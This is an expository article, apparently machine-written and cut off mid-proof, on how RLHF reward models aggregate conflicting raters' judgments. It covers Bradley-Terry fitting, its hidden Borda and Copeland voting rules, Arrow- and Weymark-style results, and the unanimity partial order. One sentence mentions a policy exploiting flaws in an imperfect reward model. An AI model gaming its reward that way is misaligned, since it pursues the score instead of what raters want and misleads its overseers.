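# Modeling disagreeing human raters as a unanimity partial order in preference learning

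## Reward models, conflicting raters and the vocabulary of preference

In language model training, preference learning means teaching a model from people's judgments about which of several responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called raters read a prompt with some candidate responses and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to give each response a numerical score. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly.

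Raters often disagree, but a single score per response cannot represent their disagreement, because one of any two responses must score higher or the two must tie exactly. The unanimity order is an alternative that ranks one response at least as high as another only if every rater does, and it leaves contested pairs unranked. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partial order. Deciding whether a reward model should keep or close the gaps requires knowing how the usual training pipeline uses a rater's judgment, as well as a few terms from decision theory.

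### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) traces the now typical three-stage pipeline to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its existing model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The next two stages started from the resulting model.

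In the second stage, the raters ranked between four and nine sampled responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four responses yield six and nine yield 36. The dataset stores each comparison as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. Comparisons are attractive partly because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

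To turn triples into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Because only gaps matter, adding 100 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by convention.

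The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for each prompt and response instead of a distribution over words, so it is called a scalar reward model. Training adjusts its parameters to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices, or equivalently to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Choices that the current scores get wrong change the parameters much more than choices they already predict with confidence. Using the formula does not require believing that human values are a single quantity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, attributes the formula's usefulness to its simple loss function. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) confirms that it remains the usual choice.

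The third stage trains the language model against the scores. A language model in this role is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training seeks the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of departure. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may wander off and exploit flaws in an imperfect reward model.

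If training could reach the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 148 times as likely at $\beta = 0.2$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, when raters disagree, an error in combining their judgments that looks minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

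### Three raters, four responses

Suppose a user asks whether the city should ban cars from its center. Response A argues forcefully for a ban, B gives a clear account of both sides, C gives a muddled account of both sides, and D declines to answer. A rater's utility for a response is a number, on that rater's private scale, that expresses how good the rater thinks the response is. Three raters have the following utilities.

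| Rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Cal | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

All three rank B over C and C over D. They disagree on every comparison with A, because Ann and Cal put A first and Ben puts it last.

Ann, Ben and Cal now each compare A with B. Ann and Cal each produce the triple (prompt, A, B), and Ben produces (prompt, B, A). The triples don't identify the rater, so the dataset shows that A won two of three comparisons, but not that the rater who objected to A here also objected to it in comparisons with C and D. A single rater who picked A two times in three would leave the same record. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to this pair alone gives A a score about 0.69 higher than B's, since $\sigma(0.69)$ is about two thirds.

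The rater's identity is lost when the comparison becomes a triple, before any fitting starts, so the loss function cannot distinguish between raters. Halpern and colleagues describe the assumption that makes this seem harmless, which is that raters are interchangeable and conflicting labels are noisy observations of one common truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds the same idea among three unstated premises of the pipeline: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The third premise is reasonable when raters waver but share a standard. But Ann and Ben want different things from an answer about cars, so there may be no common signal to recover between A and B.

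Two common practices hide the conflict more thoroughly. Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater label most comparisons, to save money, although their raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If Ben is the only rater who compares A with B, the dataset shows a win for B and no sign of disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that repeated labels could help to locate disagreement, and that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target where raters differ. Other developers collect several labels but keep only the majority's choice, so a vote of two to one looks the same as a vote of three to none. Halpern and colleagues report this practice for many prominent systems.

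Fitting one score to the remaining mixture of judgments amounts to applying a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

### Orders with and without gaps

The notation $X \succsim Y$ means "X is at least as good as Y." *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) models preferences with a relation of this kind. Every option is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive: if Ann finds B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as D, she finds B at least as good as D. A relation with these two properties is a preorder. It is strictly speaking a partial order if no two different options tie, though writers often use that name for both.

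Completeness requires that for any two options X and Y, either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$ or both. Neither of the earlier conditions guarantees this. Ann's preferences in the table are complete because any two numbers can be compared.

Whether a rational person must have complete preferences is an old dispute. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built modern utility theory on the completeness axiom, themselves doubted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the hard case of choosing whether two more people learn to read or two more people live to sixty. The answer depends largely on what a preference is. If it is just a choice, completeness follows automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something, but if it is a judgment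 about which option is better, a person may have none. According to the same entry, most decision theorists require only that the gaps in a person's preferences can be filled without breaking transitivity or the other requirements of rationality.

The design of the rating task settles this dispute. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the usual task forces a rater to pick one response and offers no way to answer that the two are incomparable. The labels therefore look complete, even though a rater who finds the responses incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

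Incomparability differs from indifference. A rater is indifferent between $X$ and $Y$ when $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim X$ both hold, as when the rater gives two differently worded refusals the same utility. Two responses are incomparable when neither holds. A and B are incomparable under the unanimity order because Ben disagrees with one direction and Ann and Cal disagree with the other. Drago and colleagues remark that incomparability is common in human feedback and that existing work on learning from preferences overlooks it.

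Philosophers have a test for telling incomparability from indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither career better. If the careers were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the careers are not equal. The same test works for a group of raters. Suppose correcting a typing error in A raises every rater's utility for it by half a point. Everyone prefers the improved A to the old one, but Ben values it at only 0.5, against 6 for B, so he still objects to ranking it above B. If the group had been indifferent between A and B, the correction would have made it prefer A.

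Critics of Raz's argument suspect that such cases reflect vague concepts or missing knowledge about the careers. That objection has less force here, because Ann, Ben and Cal each rank all four responses without hesitation. The gap appears only when we look for a ranking that all three accept.

### Lotteries and policies

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D. Its expected utility for a given rater is the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

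$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(y_i).$$

For Ann this lottery is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, the same as B for certain. Such comparisons give the numbers in the table their meaning. Ann's 6 for B means that she is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of her favorite response with a 40% chance of her least favorite. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Ann's utilities would describe the same preferences if we multiplied them all by three or added five to each. Different people's utilities therefore have no common scale without a further assumption. Ann and Ben both have a utility of 6 for B, but this does not imply that B pleases them equally.

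A policy is also a lottery, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use this fact to apply results from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. Decision theory applies too, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is about preferences over lotteries, as is its extension to people with incomplete preferences in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. The drift penalty strengthens the comparison with lotteries because it keeps some probability on every response that the starting model might give.

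Raters who agree on how to rank some responses can also disagree about lotteries over them. Every rater prefers B to C and C to D, but they disagree about whether a policy that always gives C is better than one that gives B half the time and D half the time. Ann prefers always giving C, with an expected utility of 4 against 3 for the mixture. Cal prefers the mixture, 4 to 3, and Ben is indifferent because both policies give him 5. The raters' rankings of the four responses therefore don't determine their rankings of policies.

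A Bradley-Terry reward gap reflects how consistently people choose one response over another, whereas a utility gap like those in the table reflects which gambles they would accept. If Ann picks A over B every time, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to her choices pushes the reward gap up without limit, even though her utilities are only 10 and 6. The two scales match only under further assumptions about how raters make mistakes.

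### The verdict on A against B

The Pareto principle requires a group ranking to follow any preference that all members share. In the example, B must therefore rank above C, and C above D. A can rank first, second, third or last without overruling a unanimous preference, but a scalar reward model without exact ties must put A in one of those four places.

Giving A and B the same score would not express the disagreement either. B must score higher than C because all three raters prefer it, so A would also score higher than C, even though Ben ranks C above A. No assignment of single numbers can keep B, C and D in their agreed order and also leave A unranked against all of them.

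The model can either rank A against B or record that there is no ranking between them. A ranking gives the training algorithm a direction in which to move probability, but it overrules either Ben or both Ann and Cal. Recording no ranking overrules nobody, but the language model must still answer the question about cars, and something other than the raters' agreement will have to determine how often it answers with A.

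## What a single score does with conflicting labels

A scalar reward model trained on Ann's, Ben's and Cal's comparisons has to place A somewhere in its ranking, and the loss function determines where. If the model can assign each response any score and is trained on enough comparisons, it ranks responses by Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. Ranking by Borda score is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century.

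### The voting rule inside the loss

Halpern and colleagues set out the proof for a single prompt. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $D(z)$ be the probability that the developer draws $z$ when choosing responses to compare. Write $\delta = r(y) - r(z)$ for the gap between two rewards. In proportion to how often the pair comes up, it adds to the loss

$$-P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(\delta) - \big(1-P(y \succ z)\big)\log\sigma(-\delta).$$

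The slope of this expression in $\delta$ is $\sigma(\delta) - P(y \succ z)$, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. If $y$ and $z$ were the only responses, the loss would be lowest where the two rates are equal, and the majority's favorite would score higher. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) stress in *Differential Voting* that this majority behavior holds only for an isolated pair.

With more responses, a change in $r(y)$ moves the gap between $y$ and every rival at once. At the minimum, the slopes for $y$, weighted by how often each rival comes up, must cancel:

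$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. (Comparing $y$ with itself counts as half a win on both sides.) Training therefore matches each response's overall win rate, but not its win rate against any particular other response.

Let $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$. The equation then becomes $f(r(y)) = \text{Borda}(y)$. The function $f$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$ because each sigmoid does. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

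The argument holds only if the best rewards are finite, and they are not if some group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. The example has no such group, since Ben prefers even D to A. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal each compare every pair once. A wins two of the three labels against each of its three rivals, for a total of six. B wins only one label against A but all six against C and D, for a total of seven. C wins four and D wins one, so B ranks first. Solving the equations with D's reward fixed at zero gives rewards of about 2.77 for B, 2.32 for A and 1.48 for C. The model predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, although two of the three raters prefer A. When the same model was fitted only to the comparison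 of A with B, it put A ahead by 0.69. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, B's lead over A in the full fit makes B about nine times as likely as A, if the starting model produced the two equally often.

Which response ranks higher also depends on which other responses the developer samples. B outranks A only if C and D together make up more than a third of the draws. If the sampling model produces many paraphrases of A and B and few weak responses, A outranks B without any rater changing a preference. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-duplicates and describe a loss that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones in the sample. To use it, a developer must first decide how to measure the distance between two responses.

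### Majority votes, and three other verdicts on A

If developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, the same loss ranks responses by a different rule. Every $P(y \succ z)$ becomes 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of rivals it beats by majority. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this total is the response's Copeland score. A beats all three rivals, so it comes first. Because A now never loses, its fitted reward would grow without limit if large rewards weren't penalized. Applying the same penalty to every squared reward keeps the rewards finite. It also preserves the ranking, because it only adds another rising term to $f$.

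The table compares these two rules with two that use the raters' utilities directly and so assume that all three raters share a scale.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda: share of comparisons won | 6/9 | 7/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | B |
| Copeland: rivals beaten by majority | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Average utility | 6.67 | 6.33 | 4.00 | 1.67 | A |
| Utility of the worst-off rater | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | B |

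All four rules rank B over C and C over D, as the raters do. They differ only on A, which they place first, second or tied for last. A developer who decides to add up utilities must still choose each rater's weight, which Harsanyi's theorem on weighted sums does not specify.

B wins because Borda's rule favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. People have long disagreed about whether this is a virtue. Halpern and colleagues report the complaint that the rule favors bland options over distinctive ones with strong support and strong opposition. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find it counterintuitive that, when five people choose a color, red can beat blue by seven points to six even though three of them rank blue first. On a question about banning cars, though, many people would want the balanced answer even if most raters enjoyed the polemic.

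An and colleagues propose replacement losses meant to imitate Copeland's and other voting rules, so that developers can choose the rule deliberately. Their consistency proof for the Copeland version covers one pair at a time, and in that setting the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss also follows the majority.

### Majorities that go in circles

Majority voting can also produce circular preferences even when each rater is consistent, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose one rater ranks X over Y over Z, a second ranks Y over Z over X, and a third ranks Z over X over Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This loop is called a Condorcet cycle.

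No scalar reward can reproduce this cycle, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. A win rate of two thirds corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 2$, so the three gaps around the loop should add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08, but the differences between three numbers always add up to zero around a loop. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the raters were indifferent. The unanimity order leaves the three unranked, and the maximal lotteries method chooses among them at random.

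Xiao and colleagues report that even with three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. This means only that a large set is very likely to contain a cycle somewhere, and most pairs may lie outside it. The car example has no cycle, since its majorities rank A, B, C and D in that order, but the scalar model still departs from them.

### When shared parameters reverse a unanimous preference

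If each response's score can be set independently, the scores at least respect unanimity. When every rater ranks B over C, each rater's ranking places B above C and above every response that C beats, so B must have the higher Borda score. But a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters so that it can score responses no rater has seen, and as a result it may not score B above C even when every rater prefers B.

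Ge, Halpern and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), studied rewards that are linear in fixed features, $r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of numbers describing the response and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. A developer gets such a model by freezing a language model and training a new last layer. Ge and colleagues proved that, for Bradley-Terry and a wide family of other convex losses, there are sets of raters and responses for which the best-fitting weights reverse a preference that every rater holds, even though each rater's own ranking matches some choice of weights. Their proof contains an incorrect parameter value, which *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes can be corrected.

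A small example, which follows a construction in Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), shows how this happens. Two features, accuracy and brevity, each range from 0 to 100. Two raters care only about accuracy, and a third cares only about brevity. Each rater compares every pair once.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
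| E | 1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| F | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| G | 10 | 50 | 0.48 |
| H | 100 | 0 | 0.87 |

E is more accurate and briefer than F, so all three raters prefer it. They split two to one on the other five pairs. The Bradley-Terry fit gives accuracy a weight of about −0.12 per hundred points and brevity about −1.00, so it ranks F above E. A reward based on accuracy alone would match the unanimous preference, so the mistake isn't inherent to linear rewards.

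The disputed pairs determine the weights, and they fit best when G's score is slightly more than halfway from F's to H's. G is about halfway between F and H in brevity but only a tenth of the way in accuracy, so a penalty on brevity produces most of this spacing and a small penalty on accuracy corrects the remainder. E and F differ by only one point on each feature, so ranking them wrongly barely raises the loss. Disagreement keeps the weights finite. Without it, training could keep enlarging them until even this small difference had a significant effect on the loss.

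*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward to data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements. The reward reversed the group's preference on 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. A method that directly targets such reversals reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%.

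Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule must also reverse some unanimous preferences if it uses only the majority's direction on each pair. But they constructed a linear rule that respects both unanimity and consistent majorities. It ranks responses from the top down, each time choosing the one with the highest Copeland score among those that unanimity and the features allow.

### Larger models and finer distinctions

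Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure persists beyond linear rewards, for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable bounds on the parameters. For polynomials of degree $d$ in two features, their counterexample needs $d(d+1)+2$ responses. A larger model may handle that counterexample, but it fails on a larger set of responses.

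They also found a condition under which the best linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference. This holds if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction of the feature space equally often, and if at least two raters' preferences point in different directions. Lengths vary widely in the table, where the difference between E and F is about 1.4 points long and the one between E and H is about 141. A developer can equalize lengths by rescaling each comparison, but covering all directions evenly may require new data.

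Greater capacity also exposes more conflicts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) compares a scalar reward with an ideal predictor that knows every pooled win rate, and splits the reward's extra loss into two parts. The first arises when the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a response inside the model, fails to distinguish responses that raters treat differently. The second comes from forcing the remaining win rates onto a single scale. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, an embedding that merges X and Z must predict 50% for that pair, whose true rate is one third. An embedding that separates all three removes this error but exposes the full cycle, which a single scale cannot fit.

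On joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, Dong and colleagues saw the first part shrink and the second grow as they added dimensions to the embedding. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. But an embedding that keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one can reproduce every reward the coarser one allows, so its lowest possible loss can't be higher. If each embedding in a series keeps all the distinctions of the one before it, any rise in the total must come from the fitting procedure. A firmer conclusion is that better representations can't remove the misfit that cycles cause.

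None of these theorems shows that a large trained reward model will reverse unanimous preferences. The linear theorem assumes fixed features, whereas training a large model usually adjusts its features along with its last layer. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to transformers, the networks behind language models. A network large enough to score every training response separately would respect unanimity on those responses if raters compared all the pairs. This guarantee does not extend to responses that no rater has compared. Even a network with unlimited capacity would still rank A against B, by Borda's rule.

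### What win rates leave out

Win rates don't tell a developer which option has the highest average utility. The simplest reason is that the labels depend only on how each rater ranks the options, not on how strongly they prefer one to another. In the car example, A has a higher average utility than B, 6.67 to 6.33. If Ben's utility for B were 8 instead of 6, his ranking and every label would stay the same, but B would lead 7 to 6.67.

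In the Bradley-Terry model, choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about how strongly people feel. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$, where a larger $\eta$ means more decisive choices. Suppose also that $\eta = 5$, a third of raters value $y$ more than $z$ by 1, and the rest value $z$ more by 0.216. Then $y$ wins half of all comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, but its average utility is 0.19 higher than that of $z$. If we swap the two responses, the win rate is still 50%, but $z$ is better on average.

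The pooled win rate doesn't give the average utility gap because the chance of choosing $y$ is a sigmoid function of the gap, not a linear one. The sigmoid flattens, so a very strong preference adds little more to the win rate than a fairly strong one. Halpern and colleagues note that every nonlinear choice formula has this problem. The problem is less severe if each rater supplies two comparisons and the developer keeps them linked, which under some structural assumptions is enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. The standard dataset of anonymous triples doesn't record which comparisons came from the same rater.

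Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility the missing information can cost. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. If each rater gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

however much data it receives. At $\eta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so for some population the method secures at most about 40% of the achievable average. The bound covers any procedure that turns such comparisons into a policy, including one that keeps the unanimity order.

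Standard RLHF does worse than this floor. With no limit on drift from the starting model, its distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $\eta$. The lower bound is about twice the floor when $\eta$ is large. With a limit on drift, distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$, and if the developer samples the two responses in a pair with correlation, no function of $\eta$ bounds it. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on pairwise preferences without a scalar reward, stays at roughly $\eta/2$ in all these cases. These worst-case results don't measure the loss in an ordinary population, but they rule out the claim that a scalar fitted to pooled comparisons maximizes average satisfaction by design.

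### The case for one number

A scalar reward is simple because the policy's training algorithm can maximize it directly, and it always ranks A against B. If a method leaves them unranked, some other mechanism has to choose between them, and that mechanism could be just as arbitrary and harder to inspect.

Where raters mostly agree, the choice of rule makes little difference. With A removed, the four rules in the first table rank B, C and D identically. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that scalar methods have succeeded on tasks where raters mostly agree. Many of the things people ask of a language model, such as working code or a correct sum, are tasks of this kind.

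Xiao and colleagues offer a defense that also applies when raters disagree. With the usual single label per comparison, every recorded win rate is already 0 or 1. If one response beats all others in those records, an unrestricted reward model gives it the highest score. This guarantee covers only the recorded labels, which may not match the raters' majority. Suppose a randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the car example. A then beats all its rivals in 8 cases out of 27, B beats all its rivals in 9, and the remaining 10 contain a cycle, although the raters' true majorities contain none. A network that learns from many similar prompts will also tend to average such labels, which brings back the pooled win rates and therefore Borda's rule.

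The defense is therefore sound for B, C and D. The scalar also gives a decision for A, but whether A outranks B depends on how many weak responses the developer sampled and whether anyone took a majority vote first.

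## The unanimity order and its representation by a set of utilities

The unanimity order leaves A unranked instead of finding a place for it. Write $X \succsim_i Y$ when rater $i$ finds X at least as good as Y. The order is then the relation

$$X \succsim Y \iff X \succsim_i Y \text{ for every rater } i.$$

Each rater's ranking can be written as a list of ordered pairs. The unanimity order is the intersection of these lists, meaning the pairs that appear on every one. Because the three raters split on every comparison with A, they agree on only three of the six pairs: B over C, B over D and C over D.

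The order is transitive because each rater's ranking is transitive. X ranks strictly above Y when no rater prefers Y and at least one prefers X. A new rater can remove pairs from the order but cannot add any if the existing raters have no ties. The size of a majority makes no difference, so one dissenter among a thousand raters leaves a pair unranked, just as an even split does.

### Arrow's theorem without completeness

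A rule can respect every unanimous preference and still rank contested pairs, as Borda's rule does when scores are unrestricted. One argument for ranking only the pairs on which everyone agrees starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow imposed two conditions on rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a group ranking. The weak Pareto principle requires the group to rank X above Y if everyone strictly prefers X to Y. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of X and Y to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, a rule that always produces a complete and transitive group ranking can meet both conditions only if one person is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

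Borda's rule avoids dictatorship by violating independence. Suppose Ben moves A from last place to second, just below B. No rater has changed which of A and B they prefer. But A now wins eight of its nine comparisons instead of six, while B still wins seven, so A overtakes B.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept Arrow's two conditions and transitivity but dropped completeness. He proved that every rule meeting these requirements has exactly one oligarchy, a group of one or more people (Arrow's dictator is the one-member case). The rule ranks X above Y if all the oligarchy's members strictly prefer X to Y, and it cannot rank Y at or above X if even one of them does. Each member therefore has a veto, and two members with opposite preferences leave the pair unranked.

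For the proof, call a group decisive if its shared strict preferences always prevail. All the raters together are decisive by the Pareto principle, so there is a smallest decisive group. Suppose some of its members prefer X to Y, the remaining members do not, and Y ranks at or above X. By independence, we can change where raters place a third option W without affecting how X and Y rank. Let the members who prefer X put W between X and Y, let the remaining members put W below both, and let everyone outside the group put W above Y. The whole group now prefers X to W, so X ranks above W, and by transitivity Y does too. But only the remaining members prefer Y to W, and everyone else has the opposite preference. By a lemma from the proof of Arrow's theorem, a group that prevails on one pair against everyone else is decisive on all pairs. The remaining members would then form a smaller decisive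 group, which is a contradiction.

An oligarchy could consist of only a few raters, but it must include every rater if the result has to stay the same when raters exchange rankings. Weymark also strengthens the Pareto principle, so that X ranks at least as high as Y if nobody prefers Y, and strictly higher if, in addition, somebody prefers X. The unanimity order is the only rule that meets all of these conditions.

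Weymark points out a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking many pairs. In the car example, an oligarchy of Ann and Cal would rank all six pairs, but adding Ben cuts the number to three.

Unlike the unanimity order, Amartya Sen's Pareto extension rule is complete, but its ties are not transitive. It declares a tie whenever raters disagree about which of two options is better, so A can tie with both B and C even though B ranks above C. Weymark notes that if no rater is indifferent between any two options, Sen's rule and the unanimity order leave the same options unbeaten, so either can be used to find them.

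Critics of the argument can reject independence, under which the group ranking may depend only on the direction of each preference, not its strength. Weymark observes that recording utilities would not help if nobody can compare the raters' private scales. A developer who believes that Ann's gain from A can outweigh Ben's loss has to assume a common scale, and that assumption makes other rules available.

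### What lotteries add

A policy is a lottery over responses, so the unanimity order should compare lotteries too. One policy ranks at least as high as another when it gives every rater at least as much expected utility. Suppose two raters have these utilities for three responses.

| Rater | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 4 |

L is undominated among the three single responses, because the second rater prefers it to J and the first rater prefers it to K. But a policy that gives J half the time and K half the time has an expected utility of 5 for each rater. Both raters prefer that policy to L, so L is dominated once the policy can randomize.

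The raters' rankings of J, K and L are not enough to determine that both prefer the mixture to L. If L were worth 6 to each rater instead of 4, both would rank the three responses the same way but prefer L to the mixture. The raters agree only about the policy, before a response is drawn. Once it is drawn, one rater has a response worth 0 to them and would rather have had L.

In the car example, A and C are unranked, but a policy that gives B with probability 5/6 and A with probability 1/6 ranks above C, because Ben's expected utility is 5 under both and Ann and Cal are better off under the policy. If the probability of A rises to 1/5, Ben's expected utility from the policy falls to 4.8, and it and C become unranked.

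A developer who has only rankings can still compare some lotteries. Drago and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if it has at least as much expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. For a complete ranking, they prove that this holds exactly when, for every $n$, the first policy is at least as likely as the second to give one of the $n$ best responses. The mixture of B and A does not dominate C on Ben's ranking, because it gives one of his two best responses with probability only 5/6, and C is always one of them. Ben accepts the small risk of A because his utility for A is 0, which his ranking doesn't include.

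For a partial order, the check has to succeed on every complete ranking that extends it, and there can be as many as $n!$ of these for $n$ responses. A theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965 makes it unnecessary to check each ranking. One policy dominates another exactly when we can turn the second into the first by moving probability only to responses that rank at least as high as the ones it came from. Standard network-flow algorithms can decide this in time polynomial in $n$, although Drago and colleagues know of no fast method and conjecture that the problem is hard.

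### The multi-utility theorem

Representation theorems give conditions under which a set of utilities can represent an order over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that a theory without completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility," but they did not develop such a theory. Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment in 1962. He looked for a single utility function that gives lottery p a higher expected value than lottery q whenever the order ranks p strictly above q. A weighted sum of the raters' utilities with positive weights is such a function. However, it does not determine the order, because it also ranks pairs that the order leaves unranked.

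A set of functions avoids this loss. Shapley and Baucells (1998), in *Multiperson Utility*, obtained such a representation with a geometric method that covers every case with finitely many outcomes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extended the result to outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as a closed and bounded region of ordinary space. They assume a preorder $\succsim$ over lotteries and two axioms:

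- Independence: if $p \succsim q$, then $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) r \succsim \lambda q + (1-\lambda) r$ for every lottery $r$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $p_n \succsim q_n$ for every $n$, and the two sequences converge to $p$ and $q$, then $p \succsim q$.

The theorem states that a preorder satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a closed and convex set $\mathcal U$ of continuous utility functions such that

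$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal U.$$

A set of utilities that represents an order by unanimous agreement is called a multi-utility representation. The utilities need not belong to actual people, because any order that satisfies the axioms can be read as the unanimous judgment of some committee, even if it came from a single undecided person.

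Independence means that two policies' relative merit does not depend on the cases in which they behave identically. Continuity excludes absolute priorities. Suppose a rater first minimizes the probability of a dangerous response and considers quality only to break ties. This rater prefers a mediocre safe response to a policy that is excellent except for a $1/n$ chance of a dangerous response, however large $n$ is. In the limit the danger disappears and the preference reverses. This violates continuity, so no set of ordinary utilities represents this rater exactly.

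The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes, say $m$. A lottery is then a list of $m$ probabilities, and the difference $p - q$ describes the trade of $q$ for $p$. Collect all preferred differences, at every positive scale:

$$C = \{\lambda(p-q) : \lambda > 0,\ p \succsim q\}.$$

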